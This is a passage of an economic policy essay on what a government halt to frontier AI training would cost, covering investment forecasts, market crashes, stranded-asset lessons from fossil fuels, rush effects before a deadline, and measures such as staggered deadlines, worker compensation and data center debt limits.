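Even under the most pessimistic of these forecasts, a halt in 2028 would cost more in lost investment than one in 2026. If hyperscalers spend $1 trillion in 2027 and AI investment then falls by 10 percent, they will still spend $900 billion in 2028, compared with about $800 billion in 2026. Vicky Redwood of Capital Economics expects US shares to fall much further as the boom fades, in which case a later halt would wipe out less share value.

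Forecasters have also tended to predict a slowdown too early. In July UBS expected hyperscalers to spend $673 billion in 2026, which put its forecast for 2027 at about $840 billion. By November they were on course to spend $800 billion in 2026, close to UBS's forecast for 2027, though UBS may have counted fewer companies.

Redwood's forecast depends on revenue. She calculates that annual AI revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify spending of more than $1 trillion a year. She thinks this is possible, but only if AI replaces existing companies and workers much faster than it has so far. The research firm Gartner is also doubtful, and expects the industry to spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn $3.6 trillion in related revenue in that time, according to MacCarthy and Klaus.

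If revenue grows tenfold, the buildout will probably continue and daily production will come to depend heavily on AI, so both kinds of dependence will rise. If it doesn't, investment will fall without any government action. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy by 2030 therefore has a much better reason to worry about waiting than someone who thinks AI is a bubble.

Some long-range scenarios put spending far above today's level. In Van Nieuwerburgh's central case, the United States spends $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure from 2025 through 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year (EconoTimes, *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share*, 2026). This includes power systems, so it is not directly comparable with Furman's 2.5 percent. Scenarios of this size depend on financing that companies have not yet arranged. In *The 3 Percent Data Center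 Scenario Is Not a Forecast* (2026), Greenstein objects to treating a 3 percent scenario as a prediction.

The cost of a halt also depends on when in the investment cycle it comes. Data centers take years to build, so J.P. Morgan expects companies to raise much of the money for 2028 projects in 2027. If a halt came just after a company had sold its bonds, the company could return the cash to investors, but a year later it would have spent money on a half-built data center.

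### If the market crashes first

AI shares could crash because of disappointing revenue, as they briefly seemed to be doing on December 4. A crash would lower the additional cost of a halt, because the shares would already have lost some of the value that a halt would otherwise destroy.

Suppose American households own $60 trillion in shares and a quarter of that value depends on AI. A full shutdown would cost them $15 trillion. If they spend 2.7 cents less a year for each dollar they lose, their spending would fall by about $400 billion a year. If investors' disappointment had already caused a crash that halved the AI-related value, the shutdown would cost households only $7.5 trillion and reduce their annual spending by about $200 billion. Their total loss would be the same, but the crash would have caused half of it.

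Companies would also cut back on their own in a crash. In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali expects hyperscalers to stop building data centers, lay off workers and reduce research. A ban on frontier training would then stop much less activity. But a crash would not replace a halt, because bankrupt owners would sell chips and buildings cheaply, and a developer that still had money could train a frontier model for less than before.

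The effect of a crash on the industry's political influence is less certain. AI companies and their investors would have less to spend on campaigns, and their warnings about the economy would be less convincing after it had already absorbed a crash. Their influence may already be shrinking. Members of Congress who supported data centers were more likely than opponents to lose their seats in the November 2026 midterms, according to *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026). But Republicans were more supportive of data centers and did badly overall, so the issue may not have caused those defeats.

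But industries in decline often lobby harder than growing ones. The economists Richard Baldwin and Frédéric Robert-Nicoud explained why in 2007. When a growing industry wins a favor from the government, new companies enter and compete away much of the gain. Few companies want to enter a shrinking industry, so the existing ones keep what they win. AI companies with half-empty data centers might therefore put more effort into seeking subsidies and fighting restrictions than they do now.

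If the government rescued AI companies in exchange for shares, it would lose money by ordering a halt. After the 2009 bankruptcy of General Motors, the US Treasury owned about 61 percent of the new company, so taxpayers stood to lose if car sales fell. Ramzanali opposes bailouts of AI firms and their lenders, and says any relief should bring the public something in return, such as shares in the rescued companies. Shares are an awkward form of repayment for people who want to keep a halt possible. The government could instead require rescued companies to accept limits on training, or require contracts that release both sides at a known price if it orders a halt.

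A crash could also make politicians unwilling to do anything that might add to the damage, depending on how far it spread. If the fall stayed mostly within the technology industry, a halt would be cheaper and banks could still lend to other businesses. After a wider crash, weakened lenders might not survive even a small additional loss, and a halt might have to wait until they had rebuilt their capital. A government that planned to act after a crash would therefore need to watch lending more closely than share prices.

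### Could limits let the air out slowly?

According to Gioino, some analysts argued in November 2026 that political resistance could deflate an AI bubble without bursting it. MacCarthy and Klaus quote the analyst Paul Kedrosky, who wrote that the backlash against data centers might save AI companies "from themselves". MacCarthy and Klaus reason that if the industry can support only 100 new data centers but plans 1,000, limits on construction could prevent some of the 900 that would never pay for themselves. Investors and lenders would then avoid losing money on those projects.

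MacCarthy and Klaus also argue that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend enormous sums on training because each has to keep up with the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies would be better off spending less, but each has a reason to spend more whatever the other does. If a shortage of data centers restrained both, neither would fall behind the other, and they could use more of their computing to serve paying customers.

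The first argument is sound if a glut is coming, but voters don't choose which data centers to block based on profitability, so one town may reject a project that already has customers while another approves one that will stand empty. Limits on new data centers also make existing ones scarcer and more valuable, which could shift the bubble from new projects to existing ones.

The argument about competition is weaker. Scarce computing makes both training and serving customers more expensive, and a company that believes the best model will win most of the market may give up some customers before it gives up its next training run. AI companies might also respond by building abroad. A limit on training itself would remove this uncertainty and address the prisoner's dilemma directly.

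A gradual deflation would take years, so the few weeks of share prices since the election can't show whether one has begun.

### Lessons from stranded fossil fuels

Economists have studied a similar problem in climate policy. A stranded asset is an asset that loses its value early because of a change in policy or technology, such as a coal power plant that has to close 20 years before it wears out. Campiglio and van der Ploeg (2022), in *Macrofinancial risks of the transition to a low carbon economy*, distinguish a fall in a company's profits from a fall in the value of what it already owns. The physical assets they identify as at risk are fuel that companies leave in the ground and long-lived equipment such as power plants.

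Data center buildings are AI's closest equivalent to coal plants, but the chips inside them lose most of their value within several years. If companies stopped replacing chips, most of the industry's equipment would wear out or become obsolete far sooner than a country's coal plants would. A gradual end to the AI buildout could therefore strand much less capital than a gradual end to coal, provided companies knew it was coming.

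*Too late, too sudden* (2016), a report by advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, compares a gradual move away from fossil fuels with a sudden one. In the favorable scenario, the transition is gradual, its costs are manageable, and falling asset values probably don't threaten the financial system. In the adverse scenario, governments wait and then abruptly restrict the use of carbon-intensive energy. According to the European Central Bank's abstract of the report, this would raise the cost of the transition and could cause a sudden fall in the value of assets that companies had financed largely with debt.

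*Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026) adds that the cost depends on how quickly capital can move between uses and whether the policy supports the move. Much AI capital can move easily, since the same chips can train models or serve customers. Construction workers can move too, but only if other projects are ready. A government planning a data center moratorium could prepare permits and funding for housing and power lines so that those projects could start when data center work stopped.

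The comparison does not extend to the danger itself. Greenhouse gases build up over decades, so phasing in restrictions over a few years makes a limited difference to the total. A halt to frontier AI is meant to prevent companies from training particular dangerous models, so the policy may fail completely if one company trains such a model during a two-year transition.

### The rush before a deadline

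Gradual policies can also backfire. In 2008 the economist Hans-Werner Sinn described a "green paradox", in which oil producers who expect strict climate policy later may pump more oil now, while they can still sell it. Barnett (2024), in *A Run on Fossil Fuel?*, calls this a "run", by analogy with a bank run.

In Barnett's model, oil producers who expect a cheap clean technology to end the use of fossil fuels start a run, selling as much oil as they can before it arrives. If they instead expect a costly tax to end it, and know that further warming makes the tax more likely, they hold back production to delay the tax. Barnett then tested the model on the world oil market. When restrictions became more likely, oil production rose and the price fell, which fits a run, but the result was statistically significant only for 2009 to 2019. He also cites Norman and Schlenker, who found that proposed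 climate bills moved some oil consumption from the future to the present.

AI developers who expected a training halt that let existing models keep running would have an even stronger reason to rush than oil producers do. A barrel of oil earns money once, but a model finished the day before the halt could earn money throughout it, without competition from new models. Developers might hold back if they thought an accident would trigger a halt, just as Barnett's producers do when they fear a tax. But each developer controls only its own conduct, so a careful company could still face a halt because of a careless one.

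A short notice period would not necessarily prevent the rush. A training run that needs 100,000 chips for 90 days could finish in about 30 days on 300,000 chips if no efficiency were lost. A company could free up the extra chips by pausing experiments or serving fewer customers, so a shortage of new chips would not stop it.

Builders could also rush to start projects before a halt. Brandsaas and Garcia estimate that US data center investment in 2027 could be from $360 billion to $930 billion, depending on whether companies announce new projects at a quarter of the 2024–2025 pace or twice that pace. A moratorium announced a year ahead could push investment toward the upper end, leaving more debt and more half-finished buildings when the moratorium began.

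### A less damaging halt

The best way to give advance notice while protecting against a rush is to set different dates for different parts of the industry. A ban on larger training runs could take effect the day the government announced it and cover runs already under way. Builders, suppliers and landlords could have a year or more to finish projects and settle contracts. Governments already apply some tax changes from the day they announce them, so that nobody can rearrange their affairs first. Before announcing the training ban, the government would need to set up a system of inspectors who could tell what companies were using their chips for.

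Limiting new capacity while leaving existing data centers alone protects the rents that lenders rely on. New York took this approach in July with the first state moratorium on data center construction, according to The Week's *Will data center backlash decide the midterms?*. A construction moratorium can't prevent anyone from training a model in an existing building, so it is more useful as an early step that keeps dependence on AI investment from growing while a government decides whether it needs to halt training.

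Letting companies keep running existing models would save more money than any other feature of a halt, because customers would keep paying and most data center tenants could keep paying rent. It would also have the most serious side effects. Companies could make existing models more capable without a large training run by giving them better tools, letting them work longer on each problem or running several together. Daily dependence on AI would also keep growing, so shutting down existing models would be more expensive if a government later found them dangerous. To keep a shutdown possible, the government would need to require fallbacks in essential services from the start of the training halt.

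The government could compensate laid-off workers cheaply. If a halt put 500,000 people out of work, replacing a year of wages at $80,000 each would cost $40 billion, or about 0.1 percent of GDP. Compensating shareholders would be nearly impossible, because replacing lost share value would cost trillions. Ramzanali proposes expanding unemployment insurance and creating a digital version of the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of Americans during the Great Depression. He designed these proposals for a market crash, but laid-off workers would need the same help after a halt.

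Paying companies is harder because the promise of payment gives them a reason to build more. Germany paid some coal plant owners to close their plants and used auctions to find out how little they would accept. One plant in Hamburg won payment in 2020 and closed only about six years after it opened. A similar auction for unfinished data centers would have an advantage over local votes, since companies with the least promising projects would ask for the least money to cancel them. The government would have to exclude projects begun after a fixed date, or companies would announce new ones just to collect the payment.

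Ramzanali also proposes that public research centers buy data centers from bankrupt owners and turn them into a public cloud that rents out computing at reasonable prices. In a halt, this would keep some chips useful and let the government control what they ran. Lenders would want a higher price for the buildings than taxpayers would. Ramzanali warns public buyers not to bid prices up, advice that a government would have to ignore if it used the purchases to rescue lenders. The government would also need to apply the training ban to its own laboratories, or the training would simply move there.

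Emergency lending by the Federal Reserve could stop losses on AI loans from causing a shortage of credit for everyone else. Lenders that count on this help will take more risk beforehand. To limit that, the Fed could lend only to solvent institutions, against good collateral and at a high interest rate, and leave losses on AI projects with the investors who financed them. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act requires the Fed's emergency programs for borrowers other than banks to be open to a broad group and to have the Treasury's approval, so if the Treasury opposed a halt, part of the financial system could be left without help.

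Limits on risky debt would reduce the damage from a halt or an ordinary crash, so they make sense even for people who never expect a halt. Ramzanali would require public disclosure of all data center financing, ban large loans that hide where the money comes from, and stop public companies from keeping such debts out of their financial reports. He would also end state and local subsidies for data centers. About 40 states offer them, and in Missouri a project that creates just 10 jobs and invests $25 million can avoid all state and local sales and use taxes. Removing subsidies would slow the least profitable construction without a ban.

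Ramzanali presents most of these measures as a response to a crash, but he wants Congress to prepare them in advance because he thinks it wrote Dodd-Frank too hastily after 2008. The debt rules would be more useful for a halt if they took effect before it. Bank regulators could also test how lenders would cope if AI tenants stopped paying, to learn which kinds of halt the financial system could withstand.

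Strict debt limits could themselves cause a crash if regulators imposed them suddenly. CoreWeave entered 2026 with $14 billion of debt, nearly a third of it due that year, after earning only $5 billion in revenue in 2025. A borrower like that has to replace old loans with new ones and could fail if the limits prevented it from doing so. Regulators could apply the limits first to loans for new projects and give existing borrowers several years to refinance. The amount of risky debt would then shrink slowly, so the limits would need to start well before a halt to make much difference.
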